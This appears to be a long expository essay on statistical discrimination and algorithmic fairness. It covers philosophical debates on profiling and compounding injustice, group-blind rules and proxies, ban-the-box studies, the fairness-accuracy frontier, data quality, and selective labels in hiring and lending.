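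Charging Frank more than Maya for car insurance because men drive more dangerously does meet the conditions. Mogensen accepts that this is unfair to Frank, but he thinks the unfairness is minor and that other considerations can justify it. The same goes for the sniper profile. He still has to explain why profiling Black drivers is so much worse.

He argues that an act can become a serious wrong by being part of a pattern. One commuter who switches from a bicycle to a car makes no noticeable difference to a city's air, but if commuters would together ruin the air by driving, each still has a reason not to drive. Similarly, a stop based on race adds to the many injustices that Black Americans suffer because they are Black, and that together keep them in a subordinate position. An insurer that charges a Black man more because he is a man also treats him unfairly, but it doesn't add to racial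 oppression.

This account deals with secrecy better than the others, but it depends on the premise that many acts can do serious harm together even if none of them makes any difference alone. Mogensen concedes that some philosophers doubt this. He also allows that profiling could be justified in some possible world if it reduced serious crime enough.

Mogensen also considers a passenger whom airport security stops because she paid cash, checked no luggage and made a short trip, all for innocent reasons. She chose to do these things, so the second condition fails, but she couldn't have known how security would interpret them. He is willing to drop the second condition if necessary. Profiling people by their behaviour would then also be slightly unfair whenever they couldn't have anticipated the criteria.

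### Making an earlier injustice worse

Group differences often have an unjust history, and Hellman (2020) argues in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* that this gives later decision-makers a reason to act differently. Her main example is Amy, whose partner abused her. Victims of domestic abuse are more likely to die in the coming year, so a life insurer that prices accurately will charge Amy more, which harms her again. The insurer didn't cause the abuse, but it makes the injustice worse by using the abuse as its reason for charging her more.

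Hellman extends this to the effects of an injustice. Suppose Aliyah lacks skills because the state underfunded her school. An employer who rejects her for lacking them compounds that injustice, even if the employer knows nothing about her school. In the highway case, if Black drivers are more likely to be couriers because employers have shut Black workers out of legal jobs, police who stop people by race add to the effects of that exclusion. Using income instead of race might not help, since discrimination also lowered Black workers' incomes.

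If biased managers underrate women, more accurate ratings will help. But better data can't solve this problem, because Amy's higher risk is real. Hellman therefore warns computer scientists against treating fairness as a matter of accuracy alone.

Hellman claims only that compounding an injustice counts against a decision, not that it always rules the decision out. Someone may leave a partner who is abusive because he was abused as a child, even though leaving adds to the harm he has suffered. In Amy's case, Hellman thinks the insurer should not charge more. In Aliyah's case, the reason may change the decision only if Aliyah's skills are slightly below those of her competitors.

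Eidelson doubts that there is a separate wrong here. Suppose a parole board refuses early release to prisoners who score high on a test of violent personality. One prisoner's score is higher because he was abused as a child. The test would be just as useful in a world without child abuse, and the board doesn't care how anyone came by their score. Eidelson thinks the board owes this prisoner what it owes anyone else who is as badly off, as responsible for their situation and as dangerous.

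He suggests that Amy's case seems different for two other reasons. The insurer makes things worse for someone who was already badly off through no fault of her own, and it seems to accept the abuse by profiting from it. To support the second point, he imagines an employer who rejects a wealthy recent African immigrant because of a generalisation about Black candidates that is true only because of racial injustice in America. The immigrant has suffered little of that injustice, so the rejection doesn't compound it, but the rejection still seems objectionable. Hellman replied that their intuitions may simply differ on this point.

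Eidelson's own objection concerns future effects. Inequality that follows race or sex does damage that the same amount of inequality spread at random would not. It sustains the self-confirming stereotypes that Coate and Loury modelled, concentrates poverty within social networks, and makes people outside the disadvantaged group less sympathetic to those in it. Accurate selection would keep this pattern going even if an employer could foresee exactly who would perform best, because people who have had fewer opportunities are less likely to be among the best. Having to rely on imperfect predictions makes the problem worse, since able members of a disadvantaged group often look less promising than equally able people in other groups.

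On this view it doesn't matter how the pattern arose. A height requirement for prison guards that excludes many women is objectionable if the job doesn't require it, even though no earlier injustice made women shorter. The highway stops are also objectionable if they lead to more arrests and more stigma in a group that already has too much of both. But if a practice didn't worsen the pattern, this objection wouldn't apply, and the 9,800 innocent drivers would need a different one. Eidelson presents the argument as only one justification for anti-discrimination norms and treats disrespect as a separate wrong.

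### Can a well-supported belief be wrong?

Some philosophers think the moral problem starts with what the police may believe, before the question of what they may do. An officer who ignores race must assign every driver on the highway a 1.2 percent chance of being a courier, which is too low for Black drivers and too high for white ones. An officer who uses race gets the figure right for both groups.

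In *On the epistemic costs of implicit bias*, Gendler (2011) argues that people in a society structured by race face a choice of this kind even if they reject its racial categories. They can fail to take in some information about base rates, or they can take it in and use mental effort to control the associations it creates. Either way, their thinking suffers. Gendler concludes that such a society seems to make it "impossible to be both rational and equitable". *Moral Obligation and Epistemic Risk* argues against this "sad conclusion".

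One way to resist it is to deny that evidence alone determines what a person may believe. In *Radical Moral Encroachment*, Basu argues that the standard of evidence can depend on the moral stakes, so that a belief needs more support if it might wrong someone. In *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs*, Basu considers someone who concludes from a diner's race that the diner tips badly. Basu argues that this belief can wrong the diner even if it is true and racist institutions have stacked the evidence in its favour.

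Bolinger makes a narrower claim in *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations*, about when it is rational to accept something as true. In one example, most Salvadoreans at a school are janitors, and someone infers that Jones, who is Salvadorean, is one too. If the share is 90 percent, and wrongly taking Jones for a janitor is 20 times as bad as wrongly leaving the question open, the inference needs a probability above $20/21$, or about 95 percent, so the 90 percent figure doesn't justify it even though it is accurate. Colleagues who all reason this way will also misjudge the same few people, the Salvadoreans who are not janitors.

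Evidentialists hold that only evidence and truth bear on whether a belief is justified. In *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment*, Gardiner discusses the belief that a woman at a firm is probably an administrative assistant, based on the fact that most women there are. An evidentialist can say that the evidence supports believing she probably is one, and that morality governs how people act on that belief, such as whether they hand her their typing. *Moral Encroachment and Positive Profiling* complicates Basu's side, since high moral stakes seem to make beliefs based on some racial generalisations easier to justify, not harder.

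Bolinger and Gardiner disagree about whether someone who treats Jones as a janitor has reasoned badly or only behaved badly. This disagreement matters less for designing a decision rule, because both can accept a prediction of 90 percent and still object to treating him that way. Bolinger's threshold works much like the loss function in the training example. Basu's view is harder to build into a rule, because the diner can have a complaint even if nobody acts on the belief.

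### What should a rule-maker change?

Some of these objections call for a different prediction. Eidelson's account of respect requires the rule-maker to look for evidence of people's own choices, and Mogensen's principle favours inputs that people control. Hellman wants builders to search for predictors that owe less to past injustice, but she expects this to be difficult. In one of her examples, a lender stops using income because employers have discriminated against Darnell, a Black applicant, and turns to credit history, health and marital status, but discrimination may have damaged all three. She argues that if avoiding such inputs makes the predictions much less accurate, the loss of accuracy itself shows how much injustice the more accurate predictions would have compounded.

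The objections based on harm and on patterned inequality are reasons to change what the decision-maker does with the prediction, not the prediction itself. Eidelson cites Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, who argue that a decision-maker who cares about the make-up of the selected group "should not change the choice of estimator", but should do something like set different thresholds. The highway police could know both groups' rates and still stop drivers at random. They would then catch 80 fewer couriers, a figure they can work out only from accurate statistics.

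Amy's insurer could do the same. Suppose it covers 1,000 women, of whom 50 are victims of abuse with expected claims of $600 a year and the other 950 have expected claims of $200. Charging everyone $220 would cover all the expected claims. But a rival that charged the 950 only $200 would attract them, leaving the first insurer with 50 customers who pay $220 and cost $600. Hellman concludes that insurers that act well may need the protection of a law binding all insurers, and most US states have passed such laws.

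Sometimes changing the decision is a poor way to help. Eidelson imagines a bank that relaxes its lending criteria so that more Black applicants get mortgages, but many of the new borrowers default and lose their homes. They could end up worse off than if the bank had refused them, and racial inequality could get worse too. He also notes that an employer who cares about the worst off might do more for them by hiring the most productive applicants and giving away the extra profit, since the people in greatest need are rarely the ones who narrowly miss a job. But giving money away would do less to change who holds the good jobs, which Eidelson sees as much of the point of anti-discrimination rules. Hellman treats the duties to compensate victims and build fairer institutions as separate from the reason not to hold Aliyah's schooling against her, so an employer who has done its share of both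 would still have that reason.

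## Does hiding group membership solve the problem?

Setting different thresholds for different groups requires knowing who belongs to each. The first remedy people usually propose is to delete group membership from the inputs. A group-blind rule gives the same answer to any two people whose other inputs match, so nobody can complain that it counted their race or sex against them. Liu and Molinari (2024) note in *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* that builders often leave out such attributes to avoid disparate treatment.

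An employer who can't tell which group an applicant belongs to can't act on dislike of that group. Hiding group membership can also break a self-confirming belief. In the example from Coate and Loury's model, employers promoted workers with unclear test results only if they were from group A, because 75 percent of A had trained and only 30 percent of B. Employers who couldn't see the groups would have to treat all workers with unclear results alike. If A made up 90 percent of the workforce, 70.5 percent of all workers would have trained, which is above the 38.5 percent at which promoting workers with unclear results becomes profitable. B's trained share would then rise to 75 percent too. But if A made up only 10 percent, the overall share would be 34.5 percent, so employers would promote no one with an unclear result, and A's trained share would fall to 30 percent.

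### One cutoff for two groups

In that example the test works equally well for everyone. The results are different for the two equally skilled groups whose test scores have noise variances of 100 and 300. Suppose the organisation selecting from them must now fill the same number of places without knowing who belongs to which group. A higher score still means higher expected skill, so the organisation fills the places with the highest scorers, which puts the cutoff at about 78.3.

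| | Label visible | Label hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Score needed in A | 70 | 78.3 |
| Score needed in B | 90 | 78.3 |
| Selection rate in A | 7.9% | 2.3% |
| Selection rate in B | 2.3% | 7.9% |
| Mean skill of those selected from A | 63.2 | 66.8 |
| Mean skill of those selected from B | 61.9 | 59.3 |
| Mean skill of everyone selected | 62.9 | 61.0 |
| Chance of selection for someone in A with skill 70 | 50% | 20% |
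| Chance of selection for someone in B with skill 70 | 12% | 32% |

The disparity has reversed, and the organisation has lost about 15 percent of what it gained over choosing people at random. This happens because noise spreads out B's scores more than A's. A score of 78.3 is 2 standard deviations above the mean in A but only 1.41 in B, so B has about three and a half times as many people above it, many of whom were lucky. Someone in B with exactly average skill has a 5 percent chance of selection, compared with 0.2 percent for an equally skilled person in A.

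The exact swap of the two selection rates is no accident. Let $S$ be the standard deviation of a group's scores. Since the weight on a person's own score is $\gamma=\sigma^2/S^2$, the standard deviation of the group's predictions is

$$\gamma S=\frac{\sigma^2}{S}$$

Group B's scores are more spread out than group A's, but its predictions are less spread out. When places are scarce, they go mostly to the group that is more spread out on whatever measure the organisation uses to rank applicants. If the organisation knows applicants' group membership, it ranks them by predictions, which favours A, and if it doesn't, it ranks them by scores, which favours B. When most applicants get in, both effects reverse, so hiding group membership favours A.

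The blind predictor is also miscalibrated for each group. People who score 78.3 have an average skill of 59.5, which is the best prediction available without the label. But those from A average 64.2 and those from B average 57.1, so the prediction is too low for A and too high for B.

### Different averages, and proxies

Hiding the label works more as its supporters expect when the groups differ in average skill and the test is equally good for both. The northerners and southerners described earlier have mean skills of 50 and 45. If equal numbers of each apply and the organisation sees the label, its cutoff of 60 in predicted skill selects 7.9 percent of northerners and 1.7 percent of southerners. If the label is hidden, a single test-score cutoff of about 71.4 selects the same total number of people, but now 6.5 percent of northerners and 3.1 percent of southerners. The southern selection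 rate nearly doubles, while the mean skill of those selected falls only from 63.1 to 62.9.

This gain may not hold if the organisation has other inputs. Suppose it also knows whether each applicant lives in a northern or a southern district, and 90 percent of each group live in their own region's districts. The most accurate predictor then uses the address as a proxy for region. Two applicants who both score 70 get predictions of 59.9 and 57.9 if their addresses differ, compared with 60 and 57.5 when the organisation knew their regions. Using the address therefore restores more than three quarters of the gap. A northerner who lives in a southern district now gets a prediction about 2 points lower than a northerner with the same score who lives in a northern one.

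Good proxies for group membership are common. Liang, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, cite work by Marianne Bertrand and Emir Kamenica showing that what people buy predicts their sex almost perfectly, and their income bracket, race and political ideology fairly accurately. Deleting every proxy would also remove any information those inputs contain about skill. Organisations don't always use proxies to keep a group out. Jimmy Chan and Erik Eyster found that banning the use of group identity in admissions can lead an organisation to rely on proxies in a way that makes the outcome both less efficient and less equal.

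### Taking a question off the application form

Proxies matter just as much when a law hides something about the individual and leaves the group visible. "Ban the box" laws in the United States stop employers from asking about criminal convictions on job application forms, often with a box to tick. Employers can still check after an interview or a conditional offer. Supporters hoped the laws would help Black men, who are more likely to have convictions. But an employer who wants to avoid people with convictions and can't ask on the form may guess from race.

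Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, tested this by sending about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after bans on asking about convictions in job applications took effect there in 2015. Each pair of applications had one distinctively Black name and one distinctively white name, and they randomly varied whether the applicant had a felony conviction. Many companies had never asked about convictions, so the bans didn't affect them. Agan and Starr measured how much the racial gap changed at companies that had to remove the question, then subtracted the change at companies that had never asked it.

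Before the bans, employers that asked about criminal records were 63 percent more likely to call back applicants without a conviction. Companies that later had to remove the question initially called back white applicants 7 percent more often than similar Black applicants. The bans raised this gap to 43 percent.

Agan and Starr think the best explanation is that employers exaggerate real racial differences in conviction rates. Figures from their 2016 working paper, *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination*, allow a rough check. Employers that asked about convictions called back 8.4 percent of applicants with one and 13.6 percent of those without. The paper cites estimates that 25 percent of Black Americans and 6 percent of other Americans have a felony conviction. An employer who applied these rates to applicants it couldn't ask would call back 12.3 percent of Black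 applicants and 13.3 percent of white ones, a gap of 8 percent. Adding the original gap brings the total to about 16 percent, far below 43 percent. Conviction rates are probably higher among young men applying for entry-level jobs than in the whole population, but they would have to differ enormously by race to account for the rest.

The working paper's experiment also varied whether applicants had a one-year employment gap and whether they had a high-school equivalency certificate instead of a diploma. Neither of these non-racial clues significantly affected callbacks.

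In *The Unintended Consequences of "Ban the Box"*, Doleac and Hansen (2020) measured employment rather than callbacks, using the fact that states and cities adopted bans at different times. According to their 2018 preprint, the data came from the Current Population Survey for 2004 to 2014, and the main group was men aged 25 to 34 without a college degree. After a ban, Black men in this group were 3.4 percentage points (5.1 percent) less likely to have a job. The drop for Hispanic men was 2.3 points, with weaker statistical support. Older Black men without degrees became more likely to have a job. This fits better with employers guessing who has a recent conviction than with a general dislike of Black workers. The effect on Black men was smaller where they made up more of the population, perhaps because employers there couldn't practically avoid hiring any of them.

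Later work has weakened this result. *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box* (Burton and Wasser, 2025) corrected errors in how Doleac and Hansen had coded the laws. The estimates from the Current Population Survey hardly changed, but the much larger American Community Survey showed no detectable effect on employment. In *Ban-the-Box Laws*, Kaestner and Wang (2024) found no systematic association between the laws and the employment of less-educated men of any race or age. They suspect that the laws are hard to enforce and that many employers were already willing to hire people with records.

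Studies of whether the laws helped the people they were meant for also conflict. Daniel Shoag and Stan Veuger found that employment rose in high-crime neighbourhoods relative to low-crime ones, though Doleac and Hansen object that who lived there may have changed. Econofact's *The Effects of 'Ban the Box' on the Employment of Black Men* describes a study in which employment fell by 2.4 percentage points among people with records, compared with similar people whose convictions came later.

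The experiment is strong evidence that employers who lost this information treated Black applicants worse at the first stage of hiring. It is unclear whether fewer Black men ended up with jobs. Most of the laws covered only public employers, so a 3.4-point fall in a whole group's employment would be surprisingly large.

### The fairness-accuracy frontier

These cases leave a builder without a general rule, since removing an input helped the southerners, reversed the gap between A and B, and widened the gap in callbacks. Liang and colleagues look for a property of the inputs that determines when removal makes sense. They consider two groups, red and blue, and define each group's error as the average loss its members suffer from the algorithm's decisions:

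$$e_g=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(a(X),Y)\mid G=g\big]$$

Here $a(X)$ is the decision for someone with inputs $X$, and $\ell$ is the loss function. One algorithm is more accurate than another if it lowers both groups' errors, and fairer if it narrows the gap $|e_r-e_b|$. The fairness-accuracy frontier contains every pair of errors that no available algorithm can improve on. An algorithm improves on a pair if it raises neither error, doesn't widen the gap, and makes at least one of the three smaller.

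People with very different values can agree on this frontier and disagree about which point on it to choose. A utilitarian minimises total error, a follower of John Rawls minimises the error of the worse-off group, and an egalitarian minimises the gap. Liang and colleagues prove that each point on the frontier minimises

$$w_r e_r+w_b e_b+w_f\,|e_r-e_b|$$

for some positive weights $w_r$ and $w_b$ on the two errors and some weight $w_f$, possibly zero, on the gap.

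The shape of the frontier depends on how the two groups' errors compare when a designer minimizes one group's error and ignores the other's. Inputs are group-balanced if each group has the lower error under the algorithm that is best for it. They are group-skewed if the same group has the lower error under both groups' best algorithms.

The northerners and southerners have balanced inputs. The predictor designed for northerners has an average squared error of 50 for northerners and 56.25 for southerners. These figures are reversed for the predictor designed for southerners. Groups A and B have skewed inputs. The table compares rules that start at the mean and move some fixed fraction of the way towards the score.

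| Rule | A's squared error | B's squared error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind, best for A (one half) | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Blind, best for B (one quarter) | 62.5 | 75 | 12.5 |
| Blind, ignoring the test | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Label visible, best for both | 50 | 75 | 25 |
| Label visible, A's predictions made worse | 75 | 75 | 0 |

With balanced inputs, moving along the frontier always reduces one group's errors and increases the other's. Skewed inputs add a stretch to the frontier where both groups' errors rise while the gap between them narrows, as when the organisation stops using the test. Someone who cares enough about the gap could choose a point on that stretch. With balanced inputs, no one would choose to raise both groups' errors, however much weight they put on fairness, because some other algorithm would be at least as fair and more accurate.

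### When a ban hurts everyone

A regulator often can't choose the algorithm. Liang and colleagues therefore study a designer who controls only the inputs, while someone else, such as a hospital or a bank, picks the algorithm that minimises a weighted sum of the two errors. The designer can ban an input, make it coarser or add noise to it. This gives the designer more power than it might seem, because they could turn the inputs into a single recommended decision. The other party will follow the recommendation as long as it does better than deciding with no information.

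In this setting, banning the use of group identity makes every designer worse off if the remaining inputs are strictly balanced, meaning that under its own best algorithm, each group has a strictly lower error than the other group. At any point on the blind frontier, the group with the larger error has not reached its minimum error, because when inputs are balanced, a group reaches its minimum only where it does better than the other group. A designer who can use group identity can therefore lower that group's error without changing the other's, which improves accuracy and narrows the gap.

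With skewed inputs, a ban on using the group label no longer hurts every designer. The blind rule that is best for B already gives B the lowest error possible, 75. Using the label could still reduce A's error from 62.5 to 50, but this would double the gap between the groups' errors from 12.5 to 25. A designer who prefers the smaller gap therefore loses nothing from a ban. Liang and colleagues prove that strict balance is also necessary for a ban to hurt everyone, provided each group's best blind algorithm beats having no information.

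Their example of a justified ban concerns a different input, a test for a condition that half of each group has. The test is always right for red patients but only 60 percent of the time for blue patients, and nobody may use group identity. Without the test, the error rate is 50 percent in both groups. With it, the rate falls to zero for red patients and 40 percent for blue patients. An egalitarian would ban the test even though it helps both groups. A designer who weights the two error rates equally would prefer the ban if the gap between them gets more than 1.5 times the weight of either rate.

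If the designer may use group identity, the ban is no longer justified. The designer can pass on blue patients' results unchanged and add noise to red patients' results until both groups have an error rate of 40 percent, which is better for everyone than an error rate of 50 percent. More generally, once group identity is available, every designer is worse off banning any other input that would change the best decision for some people in each group. Liang and colleagues apply this to college admissions. Now that the Supreme Court has ruled out the use of race, a university that cares strongly about equal error rates may have a new reason to drop test scores.

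They also examined two sets of health records. In the hospital data studied by Obermeyer and colleagues, they predicted which patients would have more than six chronic conditions. The algorithm best for Black patients was wrong for 4.2 percent of Black patients and 1.9 percent of white patients. The one best for white patients was wrong for 4.9 percent of Black patients and 1.8 percent of white patients. Because both algorithms were more accurate for white patients, the inputs are skewed towards them. In records of 101,766 hospital visits by people with diabetes, the four corresponding error rates for men and women were all about 39 percent, so fairness and accuracy hardly conflicted. Using separate algorithms for each group made little difference in either dataset to designers who cared only about total error or only about the gap between the groups' error rates, but it helped designers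 who cared about both.

In practice a regulator has only a sample of the population, so it has to estimate the frontier. Liu and Molinari provide a statistical test of whether excluding an input is optimal.

"Every designer" here means everyone who judges algorithms by the two groups' errors. The northerners and southerners show how much this leaves out. With the label, both groups have a squared error of 50 and the gap is zero, so no designer of this kind would hide it. Yet hiding it gives southerners nearly twice as many places. Somebody who cares about who gets the places could reasonably want the ban that the theorem condemns. (Liang and colleagues extend their description of the frontier to cases like hiring, where fairness may concern selection rates and accuracy something else.)

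### A right to equal treatment

Some people support blind rules, whatever their results, because they believe people have a right not to have their race or sex counted against them. In their view, a loss of accuracy doesn't refute that right, just as the cost of defence lawyers doesn't refute the right to have one. US employment law partly takes this position. As Agan and Starr point out, the Supreme Court held in *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978) that an employer could not base pension terms on the well-founded prediction that women live longer.

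Someone who believes in this right would reject adding noise only to red patients' results, even though it leaves both groups better off than the ban does. Two patients with the same test result would get different chances of a correct diagnosis because of their group. Liang and colleagues note that the final algorithm in such a scheme could be formally group-blind, because the designer treats the groups unequally earlier, when preparing the inputs.

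A defender of the right still has to say what it covers. If it forbids only using the group label, the organisation that marks down southern addresses has not violated it. If it also forbids proxies, someone has to decide which inputs count as proxies, and that requires information about how each input relates to group membership.

The right also protects people with equal scores, who may not have equal skill. Under the single cutoff, an applicant with a skill of 70 has a better chance of getting a place if they belong to B than if they belong to A. No pair of cutoffs would equalise the groups' chances at every level of skill, because the test is noisier for B. An able applicant from A who loses a place to a luckier one from B can complain that the organisation knew the test was worse for B and ignored this, even though it didn't use group membership.

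## Can better data close the gap?

The organisation choosing between groups A and B could also look for a better test. Suppose it finds one that cuts B's noise variance from 300 to 100, the same as A's, and the number of places stays the same. A score now means the same thing in both groups, so a single cutoff of about 73.2 works for everybody.

| | Test noisier for B | Equally good test |
|---|---|---|
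| Score needed in A | 70 | 73.2 |
| Score needed in B | 90 | 73.2 |
| Selection rate in A | 7.9% | 5.1% |
| Selection rate in B | 2.3% | 5.1% |
| Mean skill of everyone selected | 62.9 | 64.5 |
| Chance of selection for someone in A with skill 70 | 50% | 38% |
| Chance of selection for someone in B with skill 70 | 12% | 38% |

Fairness and accuracy improve together. Some people in A still lose their places, which they had only because the organisation couldn't recognise able people in B.

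Better data requires more testing. If luck on one day is unrelated to luck on another, averaging three sittings of B's old test cuts the noise variance to a third, which is exactly the improvement needed. For every 1,000 applicants, half of them from B, that means 1,000 extra sittings. The 51 or so people selected then have about 83 more points of skill in total. But extra sittings don't help if the same people get inaccurate scores every time, for instance because the test's wording is unfamiliar to them. The organisation would then need a different test.

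"Better data" can mean three different things, and each corrects a different fault.

| Remedy | What it corrects | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| More informative inputs for a group | Inputs that reveal little about its members | A wrong outcome, real group differences |
| More examples from a group | A predictor fitted to too few of its members | Uninformative inputs, a wrong outcome, real group differences |
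| A better measured outcome | Records that misstate the true outcome | Uninformative inputs, too few examples, real group differences |

### More inputs or more examples?

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, offer a way to tell which of the first two remedies a predictor needs. They split a group's expected error into three parts:

$$\text{error}_g=N_g+B_g+V_g$$

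The noise $N_g$ is the error that even the best possible predictor would make with the available inputs. The bias $B_g$ comes from using a model too rigid to match that predictor, such as a straight line where the true relationship is a curve. The variance $V_g$ comes from fitting the model to one particular sample and partly learning that sample's quirks. More examples reduce the variance and a more flexible model reduces the bias, but only new inputs reduce the noise.

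With the old test, the noise part of the error is 50 for A and 75 for B. If the organisation fitted a straight line to the records of 20 people from B, its expected squared error for B would be about 83. With 2,000 records it would be 75.1, and no number of records would bring it below 75. Chen and colleagues prove that when two groups differ in noise, a builder can equalise their errors only by adding information or by making predictions worse than they need to be.

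To estimate what more examples would achieve, they refit a model on larger and larger samples of size $n$ and draw a curve through its errors:

$$\text{error}_g(n)=\alpha_g n^{-\beta_g}+\delta_g$$

The first term shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, but $\delta_g$ remains. In one test, a model predicted book ratings from the text of reviews, with a squared error of 0.224 for books by men and 0.358 for books by women. The curves suggested that collecting more reviews of women's books could eliminate the gap.

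The gap was harder to close when predicting income. A model used census records of 32,561 people to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Increasing the sample from 1,000 to 10,000 cut the gap between men's and women's false negative rates by 40 percent. But extrapolating the curves suggested that even unlimited data would leave gaps of about 4 percentage points in false negative rates and 8 in false positive rates. Chen and colleagues warn that $\delta_g$ is hard to estimate from samples of ordinary size. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41 percent of the high-earning women and 16 percent of the high-earning men, a much wider gap than in other occupations. More detailed job categories for managers might therefore reduce the gaps that would remain even with more people in the sample.

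### Thin credit files

Credit scores, for example, are noisier for some groups than for others. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, used credit reports on 50 million Americans to study how well a common score predicted default among mortgage applicants. Because nobody can observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the mortgage, they looked at whether applicants fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan within two years. The score's accuracy in ranking applicants by risk was 7 percent lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9 percent lower for the poorest quarter than for the rest.

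Blattner and Nelson tested whether the scoring model could be causing the gap, since US law bars it from using race and its data include fewer examples from minority borrowers. They built their own models from the records of 364,979 applicants and tried fitting a separate model to each group, then giving the groups equal weight. Neither change narrowed the gap much.

The contents of the credit files mattered more. The score's accuracy was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two. Differences in the number of accounts, past defaults and types of loan explained about half the gap. Most of the rest arose among people who had never defaulted, perhaps because minority and low-income workers have less stable incomes. If so, some of their defaults may be impossible to predict from any credit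 file.

Blattner and Nelson then modelled a lender that weighs noisy signals against a group's average risk, as Phelps's employer does. Banks approve more loans shortly before government examiners check their lending in poorer neighbourhoods, and the default rate on these extra loans let Blattner and Nelson estimate how risky applicants at the cutoff were. They found that the standard deviation of the score's noise was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others.

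The model implies that if the scores were equally precise, the approval rate for minority applicants would rise by 8 percentage points from about 35 percent, closing about half of the gap in approval rates. For low-income applicants, the rate would rise by only 0.8 points, partly because more precise scores would also identify people whom lenders now approve by mistake.

The noise can also perpetuate itself, because people with thin files get fewer loans and so their files stay thin. Blattner and Nelson conclude that better algorithms alone may not be enough. Albanesi and Vamossy (2024) are more optimistic in *Credit Scores*, where their machine-learning model predicted default more accurately than a widely used score for young, low-income and minority borrowers because it handled poor data better. Blattner and Nelson's models only roughly matched the commercial score, so the two studies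 differ on how much information a better algorithm could extract from existing files.

### Property taxes

American counties tax homes in proportion to their market value, which an assessor has to estimate. Assessors usually know a home's size and age but haven't been inside, so their estimates tend to be too close to the local average. If the average home is worth $300,000 and each estimate is halfway between the average and the home's true value, the owner of a $100,000 home pays tax on $200,000, and the owner of a $500,000 home pays tax on $400,000. With better information, the estimates might be four fifths of the way from the average to the true value, and the two owners would pay tax on $140,000 and $460,000. The more accurate estimates would reduce the tax on cheap homes.

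*Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this happens in practice, using 26 million sales from 95 percent of US counties. In 2,059 counties, it compared a model that used three characteristics of each home with one that used up to 12 more. Accuracy and fairness both changed by a statistically significant amount in 908 counties, and both improved in 907 of them. The paper also tested adding neighbourhood census data to assessors' existing valuations in 1,619 counties. Both measures changed significantly in 238 counties, and both improved in 229 of them. In most counties, the census data made no clear difference.

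Correcting errors can also make a tax less fair. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed their valuations four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth. If appeals lower excessive valuations only for expensive homes, valuations become more accurate overall, but everyone else pays a larger share of the tax.

The results depend on what counts as fair. A fair property tax is proportional to value, so perfect predictions would be perfectly fair. That isn't true in hiring if fairness means equal selection rates. Smith and colleagues compare their models with current practice, which leaves a lot of room for improvement. They accept that a county with excellent valuations might face a trade-off.

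### Finding a better outcome

Sale price is only a measured outcome. Smith and colleagues cite research in which appraisers valued homes in majority-Black neighbourhoods up to 23 percent below comparable homes elsewhere. If buyers undervalue these homes too, an assessor who predicted every sale price perfectly would reproduce the undervaluation. Smith and colleagues argue that moving valuations closer to sale prices would still help, because counties now overtax these neighbourhoods even relative to their low sale prices.

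If a tool predicts the wrong outcome, researchers can train it to predict a better one, as they did when they switched a hospital's tool from predicting cost to predicting illness. This requires records of the better outcome, which can be scarce. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024) studied how a large American company chose applicants to interview. Of the nearly 49,000 applicants in their training data, only 296 had ratings of how well they later did the job. Their main models therefore predicted whether an applicant would be hired if interviewed, even though managers' hiring decisions may be biased.

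### Outcomes that nobody sees

A company learns how well someone does in an interview only if it interviews them, and a lender learns whether someone repays only if it lends to them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because earlier decisions determine whose outcomes appear in the data.

A firm might have interviewed 1,000 applicants from familiar universities and hired 250, but interviewed only five from elsewhere and hired one. An accuracy-maximizing predictor with only these records would estimate the two groups' chances at 25 and 20 percent, so the firm would interview only people from familiar universities. The true figure for the others might be 35 percent, since even at that rate, five interviews would yield at most one hire 43 percent of the time. If so, the firm's predictions about the people it interviews would remain accurate, but it would never get a record that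 could correct its prediction about the rest. Unlike a self-confirming stereotype, which becomes true, that prediction would stay false.

Selective labels can also hide unfairness from an audit. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves for three common measures of fairness that equality among accepted people does not guarantee equality among all applicants. One of these measures compares, across groups, the share of good borrowers whom the lender accepts. Among accepted people that share is always 100 percent, so an audit limited to them can never find a gap.

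An auditor can fill in the missing outcomes with predictions, but errors in those predictions distort the results more for the group with more rejections. If a lender rejects 60 percent of B and 30 percent of A, and the predictions understate repayment among rejected people by 10 percentage points in both groups, B's overall repayment rate will look 6 points too low and A's 3. Anyone estimating the fairness-accuracy frontier from such records faces the same difficulty, and *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) studies what they can still learn.

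### Who pays for the experiments?

The way out is to accept some people partly in order to learn about them. Li and colleagues built a system that ranks applicants by

$$\text{predicted chance of being hired}+1.96\times\text{uncertainty}$$

The uncertainty is greater for people whose characteristics are rare in the firm's records. In the university example, if the firm measured uncertainty by the standard error of each group's hiring rate, the ranking scores would be about 28 percent for familiar universities and 55 percent for the others, so it would start interviewing candidates from the others. If the true hiring rate for those candidates is 20 percent, their score would fall to about 28 percent after 100 interviews, and the firm would have made about five fewer hires than if it had interviewed candidates from familiar universities. If the true rate is 35 percent, the firm would make ten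 more hires for every further 100 interviews than it would from familiar universities.

Li and colleagues trained this system and a standard predictor on applications from 2016 and 2017, then tested both on 39,947 applications from 2018 and early 2019.

| | Company's recruiters | Standard predictor | Predictor with uncertainty bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic share of those chosen for interview | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
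| Share of those chosen whom the company would hire | 10% | 32% | 27% |

The hiring rates for the two predictors are estimates, because recruiters never interviewed many of the people the predictors chose. Li and colleagues inferred those people's chances from similar applicants who did get interviews. The estimates would be misleading if recruiters had spotted weaknesses that the data don't record. But the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and strict recruiters' picks did no better than lenient recruiters' picks, so recruiters seem unlikely to have spotted such weaknesses.

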